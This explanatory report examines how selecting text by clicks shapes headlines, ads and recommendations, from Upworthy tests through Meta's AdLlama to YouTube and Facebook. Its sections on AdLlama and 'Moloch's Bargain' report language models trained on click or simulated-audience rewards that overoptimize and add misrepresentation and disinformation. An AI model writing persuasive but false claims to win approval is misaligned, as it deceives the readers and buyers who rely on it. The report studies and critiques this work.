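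The studies may disagree about readability partly because they used different methods. Gligorić and colleagues recorded only which headline in a pair was easier to read, whereas the other two teams used the size of the difference. With effects this small, that choice can determine whether a result is significant.

Shulman and colleagues also ran a survey experiment in which members of the public chose simple headlines more often and recognized phrases from them better a few minutes later. Professional writers, including journalists, showed neither pattern. Editors who trust their own taste may therefore misjudge what readers will choose, which is one reason to test headlines.

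### How a 2.3% effect adds up

A small effect per word can change what a publisher prints if editors repeat the selection thousands of times. Suppose one draft headline in three contains a negative word, which is roughly what the archive's word counts imply. Suppose also that the true click-through rates of headlines for one story have a standard deviation of 20% of their average. With about 50 clicks per headline, chance adds a standard deviation of about 14%, for a total of √(20² + 14²), or 24.5%. A 2.3% advantage then equals 0.094 standard deviations.

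The best of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. Keeping the winner therefore multiplies the odds that the published headline contains a negative word by about e^(0.094 × 1.03), or 1.10. This raises the share of such headlines from 33.3% to about 35.5%. Over 5,000 stories, that is about 110 more than random choice would give.

The effect compounds if writers imitate the winners. If each new batch of drafts contains negative words as often as the last batch of winners did, the odds grow by 10% every round, and the share reaches about 57% after ten rounds. Real writers would not copy so mechanically, but Matias and colleagues report that many publishers adopted headline styles like those of Upworthy's most popular stories. Larger effects would change the share faster. If one draft in ten attacked an out-group and got 14.1% more clicks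 as a result, about 15% of winners would do so after a single round.

Negative words nevertheless explain very little about why a particular headline wins. In this example, the winner's measured click-through rate is about 25% above average and would be about 17% above average in a repeat test. The extra negative words contribute about 0.05%. Gligorić and colleagues likewise found that emotion, length, readability, articles and pronouns together identified the better headline only 54.4% of the time, and 58.3% at best when the difference in clicks was large. Jung and An's model, trained on click data, did far better on pairs whose click rates clearly differed. Wording matters a good deal, but mostly in ways that word lists miss, so banning every word on the negative list would leave most of the selection unchanged.

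### Upworthy's reply and tests at other publishers

Upworthy's later editorial team responded to the negativity finding in an article. They objected that decade-old data reveal little about current readers, that the effects were modest, and that a negative word does not make a headline negative. For example, "5 times Jimmy Carter proved the haters wrong" contains two words counted as negative but praises its subject. The team added that they no longer test several headlines to see which gets clicks. They also argued that a headline is not "clickbait" if the story delivers what it promises.

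The objection about words is a fair criticism of the method, but it does not overturn the result, because Reiss and Roggenkamp still found an advantage for negativity when they scored meaning. Their work supports Upworthy on the supposed penalty for positive headlines. An effect of 2.3% is small for one headline, and how much it matters depends on how often publishers select among headlines and how closely writers copy the winners.

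The best-supported doubt is whether the finding applies to other readers. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covers more than 150,000 randomized headline tests on 398 news platforms. On average, negative wording had no effect on engagement, though it helped on some platforms and hurt on others. The platforms' content and structure did not explain these differences. In five further experiments with 8,369 people, the effect depended on the reader's goal. People looking for credible news took negative language as a sign of manipulation and engaged less, while it could add to the appeal for people looking for enjoyment.

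Selecting headlines by clicks therefore favours whatever a particular audience responds to at the time, which is not always gloom. A publisher that wants to correct for this bias cannot rely on Upworthy's results and has to measure how its own readers respond.

### Clicks, accuracy and trust

Researchers can use the archive to show that a change of wording caused more clicks among Upworthy's visitors, but they can't tell whether the winning headline was less accurate, because nobody recorded the accuracy of the headlines, how much of the article people read, or whether they regretted clicking. The archive's creators supply the average visit length for each day, but only for the whole site, so researchers can't connect it to a headline.

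A headline's negativity is a poor measure of its inaccuracy. In one test that Robertson and colleagues reproduce, Upworthy asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss. That headline had a click-through rate of 0.92%. The alternative, a request for 12 minutes from anyone who supports the troops, reached 0.21%. Readers seem to learn much more about the story from the negative headline. The winning headline about Yoko Ono and gas drilling, by contrast, reads like an exaggeration.

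A vague headline isn't necessarily false, but it does affect what people learn. About 1.5% of showings in the archive led to a click, and everyone else who noticed the headline saw nothing more of the story. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* cites research in which only 40% of news readers went beyond the headline, and other work in which a misleading headline affected readers' judgment of an article's subject. A headline test doesn't measure how a headline affects people who don't click, so it would miss most of the harm from a false one.

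The archive includes the opening sentence or paragraph of many stories. Researchers could fill part of this gap by asking people who had read the articles to score each headline for accuracy. The covariance between those scores and clicks would show whether selection at Upworthy favoured or harmed truthfulness. However, editors expected all the tested headlines to do well, so the result would describe selection among attractive headlines, not any loss of truthfulness from abandoning plain ones.

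Evidence on later trust is also indirect. Robertson and colleagues found that the odds of a click fell by about 27% for each standard deviation increase in the website's age. They suggest that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new. Readers may have grown bored or learned to distrust the headlines, but the site's layout and audience also changed, and the click data cannot separate these explanations. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* gives more direct evidence that some readers infer manipulative intent from a headline's wording, but its experiments measured readers' impressions rather than the accuracy of the articles.

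Todd Rogers, one of the researchers behind the work on simple wording, advises editors choosing between two headlines to take the simpler one if both are accurate and otherwise equal, according to The Journalist's Resource. Under this rule, editors check accuracy before they consider popularity, so a false headline cannot win by being attractive. They have to check every candidate, which is modest work for four headlines but considerable work for thousands of AI drafts.

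### Headlines written by AI

Publishers can now use language models to write candidate headlines as well as rank them. Sudhir (2026) says in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* that simply asking a model for engaging headlines does not typically work, and that the standard solution is to train it on A/B test results. Jung and An's experiments suggest one reason. When asked which headline it would click, an untrained model favoured questions, although headlines with question marks tended to lose at Upworthy. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 correctly predicted that questions do worse, but its predictions captured less than half of the effect. It picked the winning headline 72.1% of the time.

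Training a model on winning headlines can teach it to write clickbait. According to ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks "Why" Writes Better Headlines*, models trained this way often overuse words such as "shocking", which briefly raise engagement before readers learn to distrust the pattern. Sudhir and his Yale colleagues Tong Wang and Hengguang Zhou instead used more than 23,000 Upworthy headlines to have a language model propose explanations of why some headlines win, then tested whether those explanations held up. This should help a model discard words that merely happened to appear in winning headlines. But if the explanations are tested only against clicks, one such as "readers click when the headline promises more than the story contains" would pass whenever it was true.

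## Advertising text selected and trained on audience response

Upworthy's editors chose one headline for all later readers, but an advertising platform can choose a version of an ad for each person. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has also trained a language model on clicks from such ads.

### How a platform picks an ad

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) explains that Meta runs an auction each time it can show someone an ad. The ad with the highest total value wins. That value combines the advertiser's bid, the predicted likelihood that this person will click or buy, and a prediction of how people will judge the ad's quality.

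Leaving ad quality aside, suppose two advertisers each offer 50 cents per click. If Meta predicts a 2% chance that a person will click on the first ad and a 3% chance for the second, showing the first is worth 1 cent and showing the second is worth 1.5 cents. The first advertiser would have to bid 75 cents to match the second. The click prediction serves as a reward model, and an ad that attracts clicks by exaggerating gets the same discount as one that attracts them with a good offer.

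The quality score can offset some of this. Marin Software, an advertising technology company, lists withheld information, sensational language and "engagement bait" among the features that count against an ad. These are features of style, so an ad can make a false claim in plain language without having any of them.

Facebook can use the same predictions to choose between versions of one ad. With its Multiple Text tool, advertisers enter several headlines and texts, and Facebook shows whichever combination it expects to do best, according to MarTech's *Responsive ads come to Facebook with Multiple Text Optimization*. Social Media Today describes another option that rearranges the text for particular users based on what each is likely to respond to, so an ad may have no single winning version.

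### Why different people see each version

At Upworthy, a caching fault sometimes gave competing headlines different audiences. Advertising platforms do this on purpose. Even during an A/B test, Meta shows each version of an ad to the people it expects to respond to that version, which is called divergent delivery.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, give the example of a landscaper who tests an ad about beauty against one about saving water. The platform may show the water ad mostly to nature lovers, who might respond well to any of the landscaper's ads. Suppose that 4.4% of nature lovers would click on the beauty ad and 4.0% on the water ad, and that the rates for everyone else are 1.2% and 1.0%. Both groups prefer the beauty ad, but if nature lovers make up 80% of the water ad's audience and only 40% of the beauty ad's, the water ad wins the test by 3.4% to 2.5%.

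Braun and Schwartz tested recruitment ads for the City of Detroit that reached 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw the ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw the ads for a patrol officer. The gap is small, but sex was one of the few traits the researchers could see. Platforms choose audiences using much more detailed information that they don't share with advertisers.

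Burtch and colleagues, four of whom work for Meta, had access to that information. They examined 181,890 A/B tests and compared the audiences on 86 traits, including 72 numbers that Meta's ad-ranking system uses to describe each user. They found that 25% of the comparisons were statistically significant, when about 5% would have been if chance alone had divided the audiences. In addition, 22% of the differences exceeded a fifth of a standard deviation. In 3,204 tests that compared an ad with no ad, 0.16% of the differences were that large.

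Burtch and colleagues regard divergent delivery as useful to advertisers, who want to know how an ad will perform once Meta has chosen its audience. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about wording. *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests* (2025) raises this problem in academic research. It reviewed 133 published studies and found that most had wrongly presented such tests as randomized experiments.

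Researchers disagree about whether careful design can solve the problem. Braun and Schwartz argue that experimenters cannot separate the effect of an ad's content from that of its audience, and that audiences balanced on visible traits may still differ on hidden ones. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance when every version had the same objective, targeting, budget, bidding and placement. Their traits include the numbers Meta uses for ranking, which partly answers the objection about hidden traits. But only three tests in their sample met all the conditions, and a search of two years of tests added 17. Nearly all the click data that advertisers collect therefore combines the effects of wording and audience.

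### Clicks and deceptive ads

Researchers have long known that clicks may reward deception. *The Pollution Effect* (2011), a study of search advertising, measures an ad's usefulness by its click-through rate, but acknowledges that deceptive ads can make this measure unreliable. Its model also allows for searchers who look at ads less often after seeing poor ones, an effect Google later measured.

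Some clicks don't reflect interest. In *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!* (2018), researchers identified probable accidental clicks on mobile ads in Yahoo's network and retrained its click predictor without them. Click-through rate rose by 3.9% and revenue by 0.2%. Removing accidental clicks reduces noise, but it leaves in clicks won by false promises, because those are deliberate.

*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) gives more direct evidence about who sees bad ads. It covers some 32,000 ads shown to 132 people, and counts an ad as clickbait if it leaves out crucial information or exaggerates to attract clicks. Advertisers set no specific targeting for 22% of all the ads it classed as problematic, so Facebook's own delivery system must have influenced who saw them.

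People who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them because Meta chooses ads by apparent interest, according to internal company documents. These documents are the basis of a November 2025 investigation reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' page on Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters. Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. When they were less certain, it charged the suspected advertiser more to win an auction, a measure it called "penalty bids".

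A penalty bid works as a counter-metric inside the auction. If people click on a scam ad twice as often as on an honest rival, the scammer can win with little more than half the rival's bid per click. A penalty that doubles the scammer's price removes this advantage. Meta's spokesman told Reuters that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. He also said the documents gave a selective picture of the company's work against fraud.

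This evidence shows that selection by clicks can deliver deceptive ads to the people most likely to fall for them, but not that a deceptive version of an ad usually beats an honest one. Testing that would require fact-checking competing versions and showing them to randomly assigned audiences.

### AdLlama: a language model trained on clicks

Since November 2023, Meta has offered advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text. A language model suggests variations on the advertiser's draft, which the advertiser can select, edit or ignore. Up to five versions can run at once. The first models imitated ads rewritten by other models or paid writers. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, trained to write text that people would click on.

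The researchers compared human-written versions of the same ad that had the same image, title and targeting and differed only in the main text. Each version had been shown at least 2,000 times. They formed about 7 million pairs, marked the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the winner, and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to earn more reward, with penalties for length and for departing from the starting model.

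On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time. Jung and An achieved 86.5% with headlines, but their test used only pairs with a clear winner. At a click-through rate of 3%, 2,000 showings produce about 60 clicks, and chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about 13% of its value. If one version is truly 5% better than another, it will come out ahead only about 61% of the time, so even a perfect judge of wording would often disagree with the measured result.

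Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks within each pair to the text, since everything else about the ad was the same. But the pairs came from the Multiple Text tool, which shows versions based on their expected performance. A text may have won because Facebook showed it to people who were more likely to click, and the reward model could have learned from that difference in audience as well as from the text.

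The field test avoids this difficulty when comparing the two language models, because Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned advertisers rather than viewers. From 16 February to 25 April 2024, 17,217 American advertisers had access to AdLlama and 17,632 had access to the best imitation model. Together they created about 640,000 ad variations. AdLlama raised click-through rates by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%. Comparing total clicks per showing in the two groups, without adjusting for differences between advertisers, gives a gain of 13%.

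Some of the extra clicks may have come from a larger n rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama made about the same number of ads but 18.5% more variations, so Facebook had more versions of each ad to choose from.

During training, Jiang and colleagues saw the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues had measured in the laboratory. The reward kept rising, but after a while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. They used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human preferences to choose an earlier version of the model. The second reward model can catch quirks of the first, but it also learned from clicks, so both will reward exaggeration if people click on exaggerated offers.

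Jiang and colleagues report no measure of accuracy. They measure clicks, showings, ads and variations, and the possible drawbacks they discuss include creativity and tone but not false claims. Advertisers provide a check because they must approve each suggestion and should know whether their shop offers free delivery, but they also profit from the clicks. They used more of AdLlama's suggestions, which shows that they liked the text but doesn't show whether it was true.

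### "Moloch's Bargain": training on simulated audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for false claims. They trained two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to be persuasive while staying faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

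For each source text, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 audience members. In each role, it commented on both messages and chose one. The characters came from a dataset of short biographies, and the paper's examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou's first training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred, which is best-of-two selection followed by training on the winners. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the 20 audience members' comments.

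The simulated audience then compared each trained model with its untrained version. Gains are given in percentage points above 50%, so a "6.3% increase in sales" means the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of choices. The largest gain was 7.5 points, for Qwen's social media posts after training with text feedback.

El and Zou measured harm by having the larger model GPT-4o answer a question about each message. For misrepresentation, it was asked whether a pitch involved an unfair or deceptive practice. For disinformation, it was asked whether the message contained numbers or quantitative claims that weren't in the source. Other questions concerned populist language and encouragement of unsafe acts. El and Zou also labelled 20 messages by hand for each question. Their labels matched GPT-4o's on 18 of the 20 messages for four questions and on 16 for the fifth.

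| Share of messages flagged | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
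| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

The relative increases are hard to interpret without the absolute rates. Qwen's 188.6% rise in social media disinformation is an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, far more than chance would readily produce. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is about three extra pitches. El and Zou averaged three runs of each check. Two runs flagged 26 pitches both before and after training, so the entire increase comes from the third, which flagged 18 before and 28 after.

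The disinformation check is also too narrow to establish whether a post is true. It correctly flags a post in which the trained model changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80. But it would also flag a correct number that the model had added from memory, and miss a false claim that contained no number.

### Figures from different training runs

In their abstract, El and Zou pair a gain in each task with an increase in harm, but for sales and elections the two figures come from different training runs.

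| Task | Gain in the abstract | Its training run | Harm in the abstract | Its training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3 | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Misrepresentation +14.0% | Llama, text feedback |
| Elections | 4.9 | Llama, text feedback | Disinformation +22.3%, populism +12.5% | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning |
| Social media | 7.5 | Qwen, text feedback | Disinformation +188.6%, unsafe encouragement +16.3% | Qwen, text feedback |

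El and Zou also list the paper on the website of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and the abstract there has the same figures. When gains and harms are matched correctly, Llama's 6.3-point gain in sales came with 5.7% more misrepresentation, which amounts to one or two more pitches that misrepresent the product. Its 4.9-point gain in elections came with 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism, so the abstract understates one of these harms and overstates the other. After the correction, gains and harms still rise together in both tasks, though the sales example becomes very weak.

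The full results are a more serious problem for the idea that models trade honesty for success. Under rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57.1%, but its sales gain was only 0.08 points. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between gains and harms in eight of ten cases, but each correlation rests on very few data points because each model has only one untrained and two trained versions per task.

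False claims also can't explain most of the success. Even if every flagged pitch from Llama after text feedback had won its contest, the other 97.4% would still have had to win about 54.8% of theirs to reach the overall 55.9%. By the same reasoning, Qwen's unflagged social media posts won at least 55.4%, against 57.5% overall. A developer who discarded every flagged message could apparently keep most of the gain. But vaguer exaggeration may have helped the unflagged messages. One trained model praised a watch case's "high-quality materials", which the untrained version had not mentioned.

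It is also unclear whether selection caused all the harm. Choosing between two drafts can at most double the share of posts with a given trait. If 1.66% of Qwen's draft posts contained disinformation, at most 3.3% of the winners did, yet the trained models reached 3.97% and 4.79%. The counts are small enough that chance could explain the excess, but fine-tuning itself may also have made Qwen less faithful to its sources. Training another copy on randomly chosen drafts would help separate the effect of selection from that of fine-tuning, but El and Zou did not include this comparison.

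### A second audience and a test on people

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The gains were generally as large or larger, but the harms were less consistent. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, while unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7% and election disinformation did not change. Social media disinformation fell in three of the four training runs and rose by 77.4% in the fourth.

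The repeat also roughly shows how much the results vary by chance. Both experiments began with the same untrained models, whose instructions did not mention the audience, yet the share of untrained Llama's posts with disinformation was 7.78% in one and 5.86% in the other. Most of Llama's apparent improvement, from 7.78% to 5.53%, could therefore be chance. Qwen's increase under text feedback seems less likely to be chance, because its rates were 1.66% and 2.70% before training and 4.79% after training with both audiences.

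El and Zou also tested one trained model on people. They showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to paid participants and asked which description in each pair would make them more likely to buy. Llama had written one before training and the other after training with text feedback. After exclusions, 38 participants made 925 choices and picked the trained model's text in 520 of them (56.2%). The simulated audience had predicted 55.9%.

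The match is impressive, but the reported p-value of 0.00016 is too low. The calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, but about 19 people judged each pair and probably agreed somewhat about which text was better. If the correlation between their choices on a pair were 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.02.

This test confirms that training on a simulated audience can make text more persuasive to real people. It provides little evidence about deception, because the participants had no product facts to check the descriptions against. At the rate GPT-4o detected, only one or two of the 49 trained descriptions would have contained a misrepresentation. El and Zou note that real users may know enough to penalize invented claims, so training on human choices could be less harmful than training on simulated ones.

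Published reactions have mostly accepted the abstract's figures. *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes the abstract as an example of what AI agents may learn from social interaction. No independent replication appears to be public as of December 2026. A useful replication would repeat the training several times, include a model trained on random drafts, and check the claims against outside evidence, as researchers have since done for chatbots trained to change people's political views.

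## How search, video and social platforms corrected for clicks

For more than a decade, search engines, video sites and social networks have been adding other metrics to correct for the flaws of clicks. YouTube, for example, began counting how long people watched a video as well as whether they clicked on it. Most of these changes aimed to make users more satisfied or bring them back more often, and only a few came with evidence about how they affected false claims.

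| Change | What a simpler measure rewards | Main evidence | Does it cover accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: long-run response to ads | Showing more ads | Company experiments | No |
| Bing: sessions per user | Results that force people to search again | Company experiments | No |
| YouTube: watch time, then surveys | Misleading titles and thumbnails | Company statements | No |
| YouTube: demotion of "borderline" videos | Videos that satisfy viewers but misinform them | Company statements | Partly, as judged by YouTube's evaluators |
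| Facebook: clickbait demotion | Headlines that withhold or exaggerate | Company statements and an independent study of web traffic | No |
| Facebook: no weight for angry reactions | Posts that provoke people | Leaked company research | Yes |
| X: Community Notes | Notes that please the larger side | Company and independent studies | Yes |

### Google's long-run experiments on ads

Google earns money when people click on the ads beside its search results, and a short A/B test can make showing more ads look profitable because the lost revenue only appears later. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes "ads blindness", in which people who have seen poor ads become less inclined to click on any ad. Good ads make people more inclined to click.

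Suppose an extra ad raises clicks by 10% at once, but users gradually become 12% less inclined to click. Clicks will settle at 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968 of their old level, a loss of about 3%. Hohnhold and colleagues found that such learning roughly follows an exponential curve. If its time constant were 60 days, only 1 − e^(−14/60), or 21%, of the decline would have happened after two weeks. A two-week test would therefore still show clicks up by about 7%, so Google would adopt a change that loses money.

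Running the test for longer does not solve the problem by itself, because the immediate effect of an extra ad varies with the season and with other updates to the search engine, and these variations can be larger than the effect of learning. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to adjust for them statistically, so they changed the experiment. After about three months, they showed both groups of users the same ads again. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked then had to come from what users had learned earlier. The researchers had also made a similar comparison before the experiment to check that the groups started out alike.

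That design produces no result until the experiment is over, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a second one. A fixed group sees the new ads every day. Each day, Google also shows the new ads to a fresh random sample of users who normally see the old ones. Both groups see the same kind of page that day, but only the fixed group has had weeks to get used to it. The difference in how often the two groups click shows the learning as it develops.

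Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on caused the effect. They measured quality by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it led to. Google then built a model that predicts the long-run effect from short-run measurements. In 2011 it had already changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited.

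This is strong evidence that getting more clicks now can reduce clicks later, though it comes from Google's own staff and rests on few studies, since each took months. It has little bearing on truthfulness, because a dishonest ad may not put users off if it is relevant to the search and leads to a well-made page, particularly if the buyer never discovers the deception. Hohnhold and colleagues also note that an experiment on users cannot measure how advertisers or publishers will respond to a change, a gap that later mattered a great deal at Facebook.

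More recent independent evidence suggests that users' reactions to ads would not restrain every platform equally. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension that hid ads or replaced targeted ads with untargeted ones. Hiding 82% of the ads raised time on the site by only 6%, so a company that tracked only that measure would have little reason to show fewer ads. Replacing targeted ads sharply reduced ad clicks and long-run engagement, which fits Google's finding that relevance matters.

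Facebook also keeps a long-run holdout group, a set of users who see none of the changes it is testing. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms use such groups to measure the cumulative effect of many experiments. The groups also provide a check on the winner's curse. If a company launches 20 changes that each appeared to raise engagement by 1%, it might expect a total gain of 22%. If engagement is only 8% higher than in the holdout group, the other gains were luck, faded or cancelled one another out.

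### Why worse search results raised Bing's revenue

A bug in one experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's managers used both measures to judge its progress. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, explain that people had to search again to find what they wanted, and clicked on more ads because the ads had become more useful relative to the results.

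To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × distinct queries per session.

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't distinguish a good change from a bad one. More queries per session may mean that people are struggling, while fewer may mean that they have found the answer or given up. Sessions per user is easier to interpret, because satisfied people tend to come back. Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key part of the measure Bing used to decide whether to launch a change.

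For example, a user who has ten sessions a month with two queries in each makes 20 queries. If a change for the worse forces the user to make 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22. If the user then returns only nine times a month, the total drops to 19.8, and Bing has fewer queries than before and has lost some of the user's goodwill. An experiment that ends before the user's habits change will record only the increase.

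Bing's data suggest that habits can be slow to recover. Users' sessions still differed for about three weeks after one 47-day experiment ended. Three months after a bug gave people a very bad experience, they had still not fully returned to their earlier level. Kohavi and colleagues present these cases mainly as a nuisance, because Bing was reusing the same groups of users in new experiments. The cases are also some of the clearest evidence that a bad experience affects whether people return.

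Sessions per user is hard to measure precisely. Running a test for longer, which normally narrows the margin of error, barely helps here because differences between users grow about as fast as the benefit of having more of them. Over 31 days, the ratio that determines the margin of error changed by less than 10%. A company therefore has to include more users per day, and may still miss a small loss. Kohavi, Tang and Xu later described a Bing experiment in which revenue rose dramatically and measures of user experience did not significantly worsen. This result on user experience is less reassuring if one of those measures can detect only large effects.

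Measuring sessions per user corrected an error that would have led Bing to make its results worse on purpose. But this metric tracks whether people come back, and someone who quickly gets a wrong but convincing answer may come back too. A chatbot company that judged answers by how often users returned would face the same limitation.

### YouTube: from clicks to watch time

In 2011 YouTube optimized its recommendations for clicks and views. Rachel Alves of YouTube, quoted in Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work*, said that this could encourage sensational titles and thumbnails without leaving viewers very satisfied. YouTube's explanation of its recommendation system gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on one promising thumbnail after another, and each click counts as a success, but the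 videos only show people in their bedrooms talking about the match.

YouTube added watch time to its recommendation system in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. The drop shows that the change greatly affected what people saw and that the company accepted a fall in views, its old metric, but not that viewers were better off.

Ranking videos by watch time penalizes misleading titles when viewers leave quickly. Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times under an honest title, and 40 people click and watch for an average of six minutes, for a total of 240 minutes. Under a misleading title, 80 people click but leave after one minute, for a total of only 80 minutes. However, if the video keeps hinting that the promised scene is about to arrive, those 80 people might stay for five minutes each. The misleading title would then get 400 minutes of watch time, more than the honest one.

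Todd Beaupré, who directs growth and discovery at YouTube, described this flaw in an interview reported in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. He said some viewers stay with a video because they are waiting for a payoff that never comes. YouTube also says people may watch random videos late at night and regret it.

YouTube still uses watch time to choose between titles. In December 2025 it extended its A/B tests from thumbnails to titles. PPC Land's *YouTube expands A/B testing to include titles alongside thumbnails* reports that YouTube shows the versions equally for up to two weeks, then picks the one with the most watch time per impression (one showing of the title and thumbnail). YouTube explains that favouring clicks alone could reward clickbait. Unlike Upworthy's tests, these measure whether people stayed after clicking, but they don't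 check whether the title or the video is true.

### Surveys and predicted satisfaction

YouTube next adopted a measure called "valued watch time". The company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts their watch time only if they give it four or five. Since few people answer surveys, it trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. It keeps some answers out of the training data and uses them to check the predictions.

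This prediction model functions as a reward model. Checking it against the held-back answers can reveal prediction error, at least for the kinds of people who fill in surveys, but not rater error. If a viewer believes a false video and gives it five stars, then five stars is the answer the model is supposed to predict.

YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, and says it still doesn't want to recommend them. It therefore added a different kind of counter-metric for news and information. Trained evaluators assess videos using published guidelines, with help from experts such as doctors on medical topics. A classifier trained on their judgments then scores videos across the whole site. YouTube promotes videos scored as "authoritative" and demotes those scored as "borderline", a category that includes misleading claims that don't quite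 break its rules.

YouTube says that after it began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. This figure comes closer to measuring accuracy than overall watch time or surveys do, because the evaluators look at sources and expertise as well as the video itself. But YouTube both decided which videos were borderline and measured the drop, and its definition also covers intolerant or harmful content that isn't necessarily false. Measuring how much accuracy improved would require independent fact-checks of random samples of recommended videos from before and after the change.

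The company also reports that removing low-quality content need not reduce use. When it demoted sensational tabloid videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on them.

Outsiders have had little chance to test such claims. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube had changed its recommendation system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction" and was introducing a metric called "quality watch time". The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for a healthier internet, cites a 2019 paper by Google engineers to argue that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. In his September 2026 interview, Beaupré said that no single metric is a good indicator of value and that surveys help separate satisfaction from time spent. He gave no figures for how well this combination works. PPC Land notes that in June 2026 YouTube replaced the dislike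 button on Shorts, its short videos, with a heart, changing one of the ways viewers can register disapproval.

### Facebook's demotion of clickbait

Facebook's feed also rewarded clicks, so headlines that withheld information spread widely. *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014) describes a survey in which, 80% of the time, people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. Facebook began to consider how long people stayed away after clicking a link, since a reader who came straight back had probably not found anything worthwhile. It also compared clicks with likes and comments, on the theory that people seldom recommend an article that tricked them.

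Time away from Facebook can be a misleading measure, just as watch time can. Readers return quickly from a short article that answers their question in ten seconds, but may spend several minutes on a long made-up news story. Two years after the change, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) wrote in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that it had helped, but that Facebook pages were still relying on clickbait. They gave no measurements of either.

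Facebook trained a classifier to detect clickbait headlines. A team there first labelled tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait because they withheld essential information or exaggerated the article. The classifier learned which phrases were common in clickbait and rare in other headlines, much as a spam filter does. Facebook then demoted websites and pages that repeatedly used clickbait headlines. The exaggeration criterion bears on truthfulness, but only on whether the headline matches the article, so a false story with a plain headline could avoid the clickbait label.

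Facebook made a related change in December 2017, when it demoted "engagement bait", posts that ask people to like, share, comment or vote. In an independent study, *Algorithms and Online News*, Chiou and Tucker (2025) compared visits to 136 news sites from Facebook and from Twitter, which had made no similar change. They estimate that visits from Facebook fell by 14% relative to Twitter. Newer sites lost more, and sites that were better at attracting search traffic recovered sooner. After the change, the number of times people logged off Facebook also fell relative to Twitter, which Chiou and Tucker take as a sign of a better experience.

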